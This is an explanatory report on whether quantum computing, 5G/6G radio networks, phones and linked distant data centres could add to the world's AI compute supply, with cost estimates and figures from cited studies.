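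The method combines 100 training steps into one system of equations, so solving the system once gives the result of all 100. For a model with *d* weights, the unknowns include every product of two or three weights, which makes about *d*³ per step. A model with a billion weights therefore has about 10²⁹ unknowns across the 100 steps. A classical computer could never store them, but they fit into the amplitudes of about 100 qubits.

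Wolf and colleagues add up the costs at three levels. The figures below assume that only 100 weights are nonzero at the end.

| What the comparison includes | Classical rival | Crossover size | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the quantum solver | Standard solver for the same equations | 10³ weights | 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) |
| Loading the input and reading out the weights | The same | 10⁶ weights | 10¹⁹ seconds |
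| The full training pipeline | Ordinary gradient descent | 10²¹ weights | Over 10²⁰ seconds |

Readout causes most of the jump from the first row to the second. Recovering 100 weights with an error of 1% takes about 10 billion runs. The number of runs grows with the cube of the number of nonzero weights, and the computation per run grows with the square, so ten times as many nonzero weights require 100,000 times as much computation. If 10% of the model's weights were nonzero, the quantum computer would never catch up.

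In the third row, a classical computer also has to calculate one gradient to set up the equations. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the model, as it does for ordinary training. Ordinary training calculates 100 gradients over the same steps, so the quantum method could be at most about 100 times faster, however large the model.

Wolf and colleagues put the crossover above 10²⁰ weights and 10¹⁹ seconds, which is more than 20 times the age of the universe. A model of that size would need a little over 200 logical qubits, about as many as IBM plans for Starling. But by their formula, one run would take more than 10¹⁸ of the most resource-intensive operations, and Starling's target is 10⁸ operations in total.

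### Are these estimates too pessimistic?

One of Wolf and colleagues' assumptions clearly makes the quantum computer look worse. They use an older solver because it is the only one with a published estimate of its full error-correction overhead. The newer solver that Liu and colleagues had in mind could need about 400,000 times fewer steps at the same settings, if the constants in the two formulas are similar.

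Most of the other assumptions favour the quantum computer. Its most demanding operations are assumed to take 10 nanoseconds each, about 5,000 times less than a logical operation in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. The special quantum states that these operations use up require no resources to produce. The classical computer does 10⁹ operations per second, a millionth of an H100's 16-bit speed.

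Replacing that computer with a single H100 would make the crossover size a million times larger, while the newer solver would make it 400,000 times smaller. The two corrections nearly cancel, which leaves the crossover size near 10²¹ weights, but the crossover time would fall to roughly 13 million years.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that parallel hardware could drastically reduce the times they estimate. More GPUs would shorten ordinary training but also move the crossover to even larger models. More quantum computers would speed up readout by dividing the 10 billion runs among them. But in the original estimate, even 10 billion quantum computers working at once would each take several hundred years to complete one run.

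The method also requires training to be dissipative, meaning that errors shrink from one step to the next. Training can meet this condition early on, but typical networks do not meet it throughout training. Gundlach and colleagues are "highly skeptical" of exponential training speedups for similar reasons, though they accept that such methods could replace some training if all the conditions held and QRAM existed.

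### Where quantum computers might still help AI

Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) are more hopeful. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, a review from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, they say they think quantum computers may first help AI by producing training data. AI models of molecules and materials learn from calculations and experiments, but some substances are hard to simulate on classical chips and hard to measure precisely. A quantum computer could simulate these substances, and an ordinary AI model could train on the results.

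This use largely avoids the loading and readout problems, because a short description can specify a molecule and the answer may be a single number, such as its energy. Given suitable examples, simple classical models can also learn to solve some quantum problems that are believed to be exponentially hard to simulate directly. The AI model would still train on ordinary chips, so better data would make AI compute more useful without adding to it.

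The review also describes a 2026 result by H. Zhao and colleagues, who proved a quantum advantage for a broad class of problems with classical data. The proof doesn't depend on assumptions about how good classical algorithms can become, so a better algorithm can't overturn it. The quantum computer needs less memory and fewer data samples, but its running time still grows with the amount of data because it has to read all of it.

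Tomašev and colleagues imagine a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits that could record everything a language model ever reads. Users could ask it only certain questions and only a limited number of times. Such a module could not replace high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, because an AI chip has to read billions of exact weights for every token, while a measurement of 300 qubits gives at most 300 bits.

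Another approach is to build neural networks out of quantum operations, with a classical computer adjusting the settings of a quantum circuit until its output improves. Small, noisy machines can already run these networks, but the training signal often shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, a problem known as a barren plateau. Designs that avoid this problem are often easy to simulate on ordinary chips. A 2024 benchmark by Bowles and colleagues found little or no advantage for such methods. In 2025, however, Google researchers found a family of generative models that quantum computers can train but classical ones are believed unable to imitate. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a substantial gap between that result and practical applications.

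In *Accelerating the drive towards energy-efficient generative AI with quantum computing algorithms*, Flöther, Mikolon and Longobardi (2025) argue that quantum methods could reduce AI's energy use. They think the most promising near-term use is fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task. Fine-tuning sometimes needs only 10 to 100 examples, so there is little data to load into the quantum computer. They also point out that a quantum computer may draw tens of kilowatts, while a supercomputer often draws megawatts.

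That comparison leaves out how much work each machine does. Suppose a quantum computer draws 20 kW and performs 200,000 logical operations per second, about the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Each operation then takes 0.1 joules, roughly 300 billion times as much energy as an 8-bit operation on an H100. Flöther and colleagues themselves expect that most machine-learning tasks will not benefit drastically in the short term.

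### AI chips inside quantum computers

For now, AI is helping quantum computing more than the reverse. In quantum error correction, a decoder must identify errors while the computation is still running, and finding the best correction is in general extremely hard. Google's AlphaQubit, a neural network, learned to decode surface codes of up to intermediate size with nearly the best possible accuracy. Its successor can process error data in less than a microsecond and also handles codes for which researchers had struggled to write good decoders.

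Decoding also uses AI chips. In December 2026, Quantinuum connected its Helios machine to Nvidia hardware that combines a CPU with a GPU from the H100's generation. At seven points in the computation, the next operation depended on a measurement, so there were 128 (2⁷) possible paths. The GPU returned each correction in time for Helios to follow the right path. Ur Rehman reported that, in a separate test, GPU decoding reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%.

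Larger quantum computers will produce more error data and so need more decoding hardware. Quantum computing will therefore add slightly to the demand for AI chips before it can replace any of them.

Researchers also use AI to search for error-correcting codes that need fewer physical qubits and suit real hardware, and Tomašev and colleagues think this could bring useful logical qubits sooner. Better codes would reduce the factor of 100 that error correction contributes to the slowdown and leave room for more logical qubits on each machine. Most of the factor of 10¹³ would remain, because it comes from slow gates and the many operations that a GPU does in parallel.

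## What could 5G and 6G networks change?

Faster mobile connections and wider coverage let more people and machines use the chips in distant data centres, which raises demand for compute but doesn't add to the supply. Network operators could add to the supply by installing AI chips at their radio sites and selling the computing time that the radio work doesn't use.

When someone asks a chatbot a question on a phone, the phone sends it to a nearby radio site, usually a mast or rooftop with antennas. The site turns the signal back into data and passes it to the operator's core network, which checks the subscription and routes the traffic to the internet. A data centre runs the model, and the answer returns along the same path. A new mobile generation mainly speeds up the link between the phone and the radio site.

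### 5G's results and 6G's targets

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets minimum requirements for each mobile generation. 3GPP, a partnership in which companies agree on standards, writes the detailed specifications. Speeds below are in megabits or gigabits per second (Mbps or Gbps).

| | 5G target | 5G measured, late 2025 | 6G target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | 20 Gbps peak | 270 Mbps median | 36 Gbps peak |
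| Upload | 10 Gbps peak | 17 Mbps median | 18 Gbps peak |
| Delay | Under 1 ms, radio link only | 42 ms, round trip to a server | 1 ms, radio link only |

The measured figures come from Ookla speed tests, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Global 5G standalone dynamic shifts from coverage to capability* and by ISPreview. They cover standalone 5G, which does not rely on a 4G core network and accounted for only 17.6% of 5G tests. The 5G peaks are calculated from a proposal by the industry association 6G-IA (2025), which gave its proposed 6G speeds as multiples of 5G's.

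Peak speeds assume ideal conditions and a lot of radio spectrum. The 36 Gbps peak that 3GPP agreed for 6G requires 600 MHz, according to *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). If 6G users get the same small fraction of the peak as 5G users do now, the median speed would be about 485 Mbps for downloads and 30 Mbps for uploads. The agreed peak is below the 50 to 200 Gbps in ITU's earlier 6G framework, which *Will there be a 7G?* (2026) describes.

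The 1 ms delay targets apply only to the most demanding services. *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (2025) found that the lowest end-to-end delay was 6 ms, against a target of 2 ms, and the median was around 50 ms. ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026) warns that the 6G requirements do not guarantee performance in real networks either.

An ITU working party agreed on 20 draft requirements for 6G in February 2026 and sent them for approval at a meeting scheduled for 1 December. 3GPP plans to write the first 6G specifications between March 2027 and December 2028 and to freeze the last technical details in March 2029. ITU should publish the final standard by June 2030, according to Lee's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, and the first commercial networks should open around the same time.

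The research firm Omdia expects 424 million 6G subscriptions in 2031, or about 4% of all mobile subscriptions, according to Baburajan's *Global 6G Subscribers to Reach 424 Million by 2031* (2026). The transition should be fairly gradual because 3GPP designed 6G to reuse existing 5G sites.

### Text needs very little from the network

A token averages about four characters, or 32 bits. A model that writes 35 tokens a second therefore sends:

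35 × 32 = 1,120 bits per second

That is about 1 kilobit per second, and the median 5G download speed is 240,000 times higher. Addresses and formatting make the real stream many times larger, but it still uses a tiny part of the connection.

Even the whole world's AI text would make up only around 0.02% of mobile traffic if all of it went over mobile networks. The estimated 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026 would be about 0.05 exabytes a month as plain text (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Mobile networks carried 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026, about 77% of it video (Baburajan, 2026, *Ericsson Mobility Report*).

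Delay matters little for text either. At 35 tokens a second, each token takes about 29 ms to write. The network doesn't add its delay to every token, because the model keeps writing while earlier tokens travel. It only postpones the start of the answer. Mavrakis (2026), in *AI grid may be the next telecoms arms race*, gives typical figures of up to 100 ms for the network's round trip and 160 ms for reading a 1,000-token prompt. With an answer of 300 tokens, the total is:

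100 ms (network) + 160 ms (reading) + 8,570 ms (writing) ≈ 8.8 seconds

Cutting the network's share to 10 ms would save about 1% of the wait.

The radio link causes only part of the network delay. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (2026) cites measurements of about 7 ms for the radio network, plus 10 ms to reach a server at the edge of the operator's network or 31 to 36 ms to reach one farther away. Eliminating the radio delay would save about 7 ms, a quarter of the time it takes to write one token. Moving the server to the edge would save 21 to 26 ms, which is less than the time for one token.

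Ookla's *Beyond Download Speed* (2026) sets a maximum delay of 50 ms for text AI, and 18 of the 22 national markets it covers meet that limit. The United States missed it at 50.5 ms, according to Telecompetitor, but no reader would notice the extra half a millisecond. Congestion is a bigger problem. Ookla found that delay rises by a factor of 3.7 to 11.4 when networks are under load. A normal delay of 42 ms would become 155 to 480 ms, long enough to make a spoken conversation awkward. Standalone 5G lets operators reduce this delay by reserving part of the network for urgent traffic.

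### Video from glasses, robots and vehicles

Smart glasses and robots may send continuous video to a model, so they depend on upload speed. Ookla's upload target for this kind of use is 20 Mbps, and fewer than half of the 86 operators it tested reach that speed. The typical operator devotes only about 10% of its capacity to uploads. American operators devote 5.1%, down from 8% in 2023, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026).

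Someone who wore such glasses for an hour a day, uploading at 20 Mbps, would upload about 270 gigabytes a month. The average smartphone now uses 25 gigabytes a month in total.

3GPP's draft 6G requirements include two targets for generative AI, a 400-kilobyte image in 50 ms and a 20-megabyte video clip in 400 ms. The required speeds are:

- image: 3.2 megabits ÷ 0.05 s = 64 Mbps
- video clip: 160 megabits ÷ 0.4 s = 400 Mbps

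These speeds match the range 3GPP gives for uploads to AI running at the network's edge. At today's median upload speed, the image would take about 0.2 seconds and the clip 9.5 seconds. 6G could make a real difference here, though a median of 30 Mbps would still be well short of both targets.

Vehicles also need short delays. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 100 ms, and Mavrakis puts the acceptable delay for such uses at around 10 ms. The 7 ms radio delay and the 10 ms to an edge server add up to 17 ms before the model runs. Only a chip at the radio site or in the vehicle could meet the 10 ms limit. Since a car also has to brake where there is no coverage, the most urgent decisions will probably still be made on board.

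Less urgent work can run elsewhere. T-Mobile demonstrated a delivery robot whose whole voice system ran at the network's edge, according to RCR Wireless News' *The CPU vs. GPU debate has come for the AI-native cell tower*. This saves battery power and hardware in the robot, but it moves the computation to another chip without adding computing capacity.

Wider coverage will bring in more users. Baburajan reported that 5G would cover 65% of the world's population by the end of 2026, 400 million more people than a year earlier, but only about 20% of people in Africa. Since 4G already carries text easily, extending 5G should help video more than chatbots.

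### Sharing chips between radio and AI work

Radio sites already do a lot of computing because they have to correct the errors in every incoming signal within about a millisecond. Most use custom chips for this. In an AI radio access network (AI-RAN), the same GPU can process signals and run AI models. *Eunoia* (2026) sets out three uses distinguished by the AI-RAN Alliance, an industry group: improving the radio network with AI, serving AI to the network's users, and running unrelated AI work alongside the radio software. Improving the radio network doesn't add to the compute available for other AI work.

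Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaver*, measured how much GPU capacity radio processing leaves free. They ran error correction, the heaviest part of signal processing, on a small Nvidia computer and replayed traffic from six real sites. In the worst case, the work took 0.7 ms and occupied about 35% of the GPU's processing units. It used 12% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity but up to 60% of its memory bandwidth. Between 40% and 85% of the GPU's capacity was unused.

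The spare capacity comes in short, irregular bursts, so it is hard to use. Xue and colleagues built a scheduler that smooths the radio work and reserves a steady share of the chip for it, then lets AI training use the rest. On eight test sites it used up to 83% of the spare capacity, and training ran 2.1 to 3.7 times as fast as with other methods. Training suits these chips because it needs arithmetic, which the radio work barely uses. Generating answers needs memory bandwidth, so it would compete more directly with the radio work. The measurements probably overstate the spare capacity of a complete AI-RAN, because only error correction ran on the GPU, while Nvidia's software can run all the signal processing there.

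Operators have shown on a small scale that radio and AI work can share hardware. T-Mobile processed radio signals and ran AI video captioning on a single GH200, a server chip that combines a CPU with an H100-generation GPU. It has also completed a live voice call on Nokia's AI-RAN platform, and the Finnish operator Elisa has run voice, mobile data and AI work on it simultaneously, according to Tomás's *Nokia says AI-RAN nears commercial deployment as radio networks grow 10%* (2026). Converge Digest reported that SoftBank has used spare capacity to run AI work for third parties.

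Most published gains are in radio performance. T-Mobile and Ericsson reported almost 10% more data from the same spectrum and downloads up to 15% faster. Nokia's trials carried 20% more data per unit of spectrum (Daws, 2026, *Nokia AI-RAN trials yield 20% spectral efficiency gain*). Nokia is aiming for gains of 50% by 2027 and over 100% by 2028. A study commissioned by Nokia describes the 50% as a best case for busy sites with advanced antennas, according to Fierce Network's *Nokia’s AI-RAN pitch gets reality check in new study*. Nokia plans to sell the 5G version of its AI-RAN technology commercially from late 2027.

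### How much compute could radio sites add?

Xue and colleagues' assumptions imply that GPUs at radio sites could supply about 1 million H100e, probably about 2.5% of the world's GPU capacity. They start with 20 million 4G and 5G cells, the areas that individual antennas serve, and assume one GH200 server for every 20 cells, which gives a million servers. They suggest that this could rival the world's existing capacity, which they put at about 4 million H100e, but chipmakers had probably sold over 40 million by the autumn of 2026.

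Putting one chip at every site would give a larger number. With three cells per site, 20 million cells make about 6.7 million sites. The next table shows the result if each chip is as fast as an H100 and 40% to 85% of its capacity is free for AI work. The last column uses a world stock of 42 million H100e.

| Share of sites with a chip | Chips installed | Spare capacity (H100e) | Share of world stock, autumn 2026 |
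|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67,000 | 27,000–57,000 | About 0.1% |
| 5% | 330,000 | 130,000–280,000 | 0.3%–0.7% |
| 20% | 1.3 million | 0.5–1.1 million | 1.3%–2.7% |
| 100% | 6.7 million | 2.7–5.7 million | 6%–13% |

The 20% row is an optimistic case for 2031. According to the study for Nokia, about 20% of sites carry 60% to 70% of traffic, and GPUs make the most sense at those sites. But those busy sites would also have the least capacity to spare. Even in this optimistic case, the total would be smaller than the 1.475 million H100e at Colossus 2, a single site.

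World supply will also have grown a lot by then. At Rubin's efficiency, the 370 GW that *Europe 2031* projects would power roughly 560 to 900 million H100e, so one H100 at every radio site on Earth would add about 1%. Faster chips would add more, but a single Rubin draws around 2 kilowatts, and many sites would need more power and cooling to run one.

These figures also overstate how much radio sites would add to the total supply of compute. A GPU for a radio site uses the same scarce wafers, and often the same scarce memory, as one for a data centre. As long as chip production limits supply, putting GPUs at radio sites mostly moves compute from one place to another. Radio sites would help more if electricity became the tighter limit, because they already have grid connections.

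### The business case

Vendors argue that operators could earn money from hardware that would otherwise sit idle at night. Nvidia's Huang said AI-RAN would turn the radio network into a "planet-scale AI computer", according to Fierce Network's *Nokia AI-RAN claims are ambitious but analysts are skeptical*. Supporters add that many small sites avoid the power and cooling problems of giant data centres and keep data inside a country. Nvidia also argues that radio equipment sales are too small to keep funding custom chips, so general-purpose processors will replace them.

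If an operator needs the GPU for its radio work anyway, running AI on it in quiet hours costs little more than the electricity. The argument is much weaker if the operator has to buy the GPU specifically for AI.

Mavrakis estimates that it would cost T-Mobile $3.7 billion by 2035 to equip 13,000 American rooftop sites with $60,000 servers, including installation and cooling, or about $285,000 per site. At $45 billion per gigawatt, a data centre full of Rubin chips costs about $19,000 to $30,000 per H100e. If each site's server were as fast as one H100, its computing power would cost roughly 10 to 15 times as much per H100e as in the data centre. With a B200 in each server, it would cost about 4 to 6 times as much. Part of the money would replace radio equipment that the operator needs anyway, but the gap is large. With one H100e per site, all 13,000 sites together would have less than 1%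 of Colossus 2's computing power.

Demand for AI work on radio equipment is also limited, according to STL Partners (2025). The Fierce Network opinion article *Do telecom RANs really need GPUs for AI-RAN?* reports no sign of customers asking for low-delay AI on public mobile networks. Verizon's technology chief doubts that a wide rollout makes sense, and Telus and Orange see no solid business case, according to PhoneArena. Ericsson's engineers argue that the AI models used for radio work are small enough to run without a GPU.

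The record of 5G is a reason for caution. Its backers also promised new revenue from edge computing, but Udayan Mukherjee, Nokia's technology chief for radio networks, told Fierce Network that "nothing really happened". The operators' association GSMA expects 6G to add $1.24 trillion a year to the world economy by 2040, as Baburajan reported in *GSMA* (2026), but this is a forecast of economic benefit rather than operators' revenue.

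Regional sites look more practical than radio masts for hosting AI servers. Mavrakis expects operators to start at core network locations, of which a country typically has fewer than ten, and to move closer to users only when customers need shorter delays. Far more users would then share the cost of each server than at a mast, and batching their requests would make the chips more productive.

### AI on phones and other devices

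Many new phones have a neural processing unit, a small AI accelerator built into the main chip. If a high-end phone can do 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, fifty such phones would match the arithmetic speed of one H100. A billion would match 20 million H100s, or nearly half the world's AI compute stock in the autumn of 2026.

Memory makes most of that arithmetic unusable for language models. Suppose the phone has 12 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 70 gigabytes per second. Kimi K2.6, the open model described earlier, takes up about 500 gigabytes and does not fit. A model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits takes up 1.5 gigabytes, so the phone can write at most:

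70 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 47 tokens per second

This is fast enough for one reader. But each token takes only about 6 billion operations, so the phone uses 0.7% of its arithmetic speed. A data centre avoids this waste by batching requests from many users, but a phone has only one user. If a billion phones generated text at once, they would do about as much useful arithmetic as 140,000 H100s.

Moving small models to phones also frees very few chips in data centres. Suppose a billion people each send 8,000 tokens a day to a 3-billion-weight model and receive 1,000 back. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, the number of chips needed is:

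10⁹ people × 9,000 tokens × 6 × 10⁹ operations ÷ (86,400 seconds × 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 800 H100s

Even if busy hours and memory limits raised this tenfold, it would be about 0.02% of the world's stock. Most demand for compute comes from training and from large models, especially agents with long prompts, and phones cannot take over that work.

Phones are better suited to short private tasks such as dictation, translation, photo editing and summarising messages. Running these locally keeps the data on the device and works without a connection. The phone can send tasks that are too hard for it to a data centre, and Ookla expects this to make AI traffic more irregular. Smart glasses have even less room for batteries and memory than phones, so they will probably depend on a nearby phone or the network for anything beyond simple tasks.

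## Can distant data centres work as one?

Distant data centres can train one model together if the links between them are fast enough, or if the sites exchange data less often. Companies are interested mainly because it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of power at each of many sites than several gigawatts at one. Linking sites lets a single job use more chips, but it doesn't increase the total supply.

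### Why training needs constant exchange

Most multi-site training uses data parallelism, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model. Each training step then works like this:

1. Each site takes its share of the next batch of training data.
2. It calculates a gradient (a suggested change to each weight) from that share.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site makes the same change to its copy and starts the next batch.

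If the copies of the model didn't exchange gradients, they would diverge into several weaker models. A gradient has one number for each weight, so every exchange is about as large as the model.

Chips in one server typically exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, servers in one cluster exchange tens of gigabytes per second, and home internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, in *Agora*). The cluster network is therefore about a thousand times faster than the internet connection. An operator can run short cables to every server inside a building, but between cities all the chips share a limited number of fibres, which are expensive to bury and need amplifiers along the way. Distance also adds delay, because light in a fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, while messages within a cluster take a few thousandths of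 a millisecond.

### How long does an exchange take?

The basic calculation is:

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ link speed

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 terabits, or 2 terabytes. Sending it takes 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second (Tbps) and about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gbps).

Long-distance fibre can be much faster than either. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000 km line and found that a single wavelength could carry 52 billion 16-bit values a second, enough to send the trillion-weight update in 19 seconds. A pair of fibres with 64 channels of 800 Gbps each would take 0.3 seconds.

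The table shows the share of time the chips spend computing if each batch takes 5 seconds and the chips wait during every exchange. It assumes each exchange sends one copy of the update in each direction. Averaging among many sites can take nearly twice as long.

| Link speed | Exchange after every batch | Every 100 batches | Every 500 batches | Every 500 batches, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
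| 1 Gbps | 0.03% | 3% | 14% | 38% |
| 10 Gbps | 0.3% | 24% | 61% | 86% |
| 100 Gbps | 3% | 76% | 94% | 98% |
| 1 Tbps | 24% | 97% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 51 Tbps (one fibre pair) | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A developer can therefore either pay for a very fast link and train as usual, or keep a slow link and change the training method.

### Dedicated fibre between campuses

Large companies have mostly chosen fast links. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Aigazine reported that the training ran at over 96% of its normal speed.

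Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, to run as one system, GeekWire reported. The company's dedicated AI network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some repurposed, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Microsoft explains in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it linked the sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

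Epoch AI worked out whether the same approach could support a 10 GW training run, including cooling. Its design puts data centres near 23 American gas power plants with spare capacity and joins them in a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, that makes about 1.8 million batches of 4.8 seconds each. Each exchange over links of 6,000 Tbps takes:

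72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6,000 Tbps + 24 ms of travel time ≈ 0.22 seconds

That would lengthen training by less than 5%, even if no computing took place during the exchanges.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The estimate covers fibre and switches but not the optical modules at the two ends of each channel. At 800 Gbps per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 modules. If each cost $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion, and the network would still cost around 4% as much as building the data centres.

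The batch size matters more than the price of the fibre. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from experiments on much smaller training runs, and DeepSeek's V3 model used batches of at most 63 million. If the 72-trillion-weight model could not use larger batches than that efficiently, each batch would take only 0.27 seconds and the exchanges would add almost 80% to the training time. Faster links could reduce this, but the 24 ms of travel time alone would add 9%.

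Moving data inside each data centre may limit such a run more than distance does. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, found that three-month runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations would be inefficient with the technology of the time, because moving data within and between chips would take too long. The 10 GW run would use 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Its design assumes that engineers have already solved the coordination problems inside each data centre, so it shows only that long-distance links need not add a serious new obstacle.

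Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power. Each long link is another possible point of failure, and a network across several states needs many permits. A large campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need much more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to spread training across sites mainly for runs that need more than 10 GW.

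### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, is the best-known method for slow links. It has two levels of training:

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of batches, often 100 or more.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from its starting weights, which gives one update covering all those batches.
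4. The sites average their updates. A second optimiser applies the average, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Every site copies the resulting weights and begins the next round.

If the sites exchange data every 500 batches instead of after every batch, they send 500 times less of it, and model quality fell only slightly in the original experiments. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) gives a small example with two machines. The language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 34.1 with an exchange after every batch to 35.4 with one every 128 batches and 36.4 with one every 512.

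Adding sites also reduces model quality. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, training on 10,000 machines would take about six times as much compute as training in one place, while training across 23 sites would take 1.8 times as much. A company that can afford dedicated fibre would therefore lose far less compute by buying it.

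Later methods send even less data. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. With 4-bit updates, it needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. Other methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round.

DiLoCo's sites still have to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Google in which a central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, averages them and sends back the result. The program gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails or falls behind catches up later, while the others keep training.

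*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulates training a model with 5 billion weights across eight data centres. To keep chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 198 Gbps of bandwidth, while the paper's method needed 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit updates. The team also used the method to train a real model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training ran about as fast as in a single data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than 20 times slower, but the paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth.

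The team reports that models with up to 9 billion weights matched ordinary training on benchmarks. Across the three model sizes, text scores changed by between −0.7 and +0.3 points, while vision scores fell by 0.8 to 2.1. These tests rule out a large loss of quality but not a moderate one. In the team's own results, giving a small model ten times more training data raised its text score by 6.7 points and its vision score by 9.6, so cutting compute by a factor of 1.5 should lower the text score by about 1 point and the vision score by about 2.

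### The largest public runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet for which full results have been published. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards. Each participant held only a few of the model's layers and compressed the intermediate results about a hundredfold before passing them to the next participant. Participants joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run.

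| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Participants or sites | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 82% of time spent computing |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | – |
| Nvidia's two-site test (2025) | 340 billion | – | 2 | Over 96% of normal speed |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 on average | 94.5% of time spent computing |
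| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | – | 8 groups of chips in four regions | About the same speed as one site |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 over the whole run | 63% as many tokens per unit of compute as H100s in one place |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Time spent computing, for example, ignores any loss of quality from exchanging updates less often.

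Covenant-72B also needed faster connections than its published download limit suggests. Participants sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, so one update came to about 16 gigabits. Lidin and colleagues give the download limit as 500 megabits per second. At that speed, downloading updates from 19 other participants would take about 10 minutes rather than the published 70 seconds. The published time fits a limit of 500 megabytes per second, or 4 Gbps, so the stated units are probably wrong.

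The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. The comparison shows that the method works at this size, but it doesn't precisely measure how much the method reduces performance, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data.

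### How far can training over the internet grow?

Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth as many as Grok 4, the largest training run known in 2025. Its 160 B200s amount to about 400 H100e, less than 0.03% of Colossus 2's computing power.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with 5x for leading models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because organisers would have to find enough participants. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have supported a 100-day training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Bitcoin's network is much larger, with around $30 billion of equipment, but it pays its participants. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow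 30 to 3,000 times larger.

Even if they don't reach the frontier, such runs could weaken regulation that relies on monitoring large data centres. Linked corporate campuses would not pose the same problem, because they are few and easy to find.

### Reinforcement learning and inference over distance

Reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of the training of reasoning models, needs less communication. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which each site can do alone.

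The generating sites can use a model that is two to five updates old. Sending a trillion 8-bit weights over a 10 Gbps link takes 13 minutes, and a site can keep using its previous copy in the meantime. The sites send back mostly text, so even a rack producing 400,000 tokens a second needs only about 13 Mbps. INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect, combined output from more than 800 machines. Its generating machines used about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

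Inference is easier still, because one user's request does not depend on another's. Once a site has a copy of the model, it can answer without contacting other sites, and only the prompts and answers have to travel. But each copy should stay in one place, because splitting a model between cities 1,000 km apart would add a round trip of about 10 ms to every token. That delay alone would limit each user to about 100 tokens per second.

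### What does linking add to supply?

Epoch AI's 10 GW network would need about 3.7 million GPUs whether they were on one campus or spread across 23. A forecast of world supply already counts those chips, so adding a separate gain for linking sites would count them twice. But linking can raise the amount of compute in use if it lets owners install chips where power is available instead of leaving them in storage.

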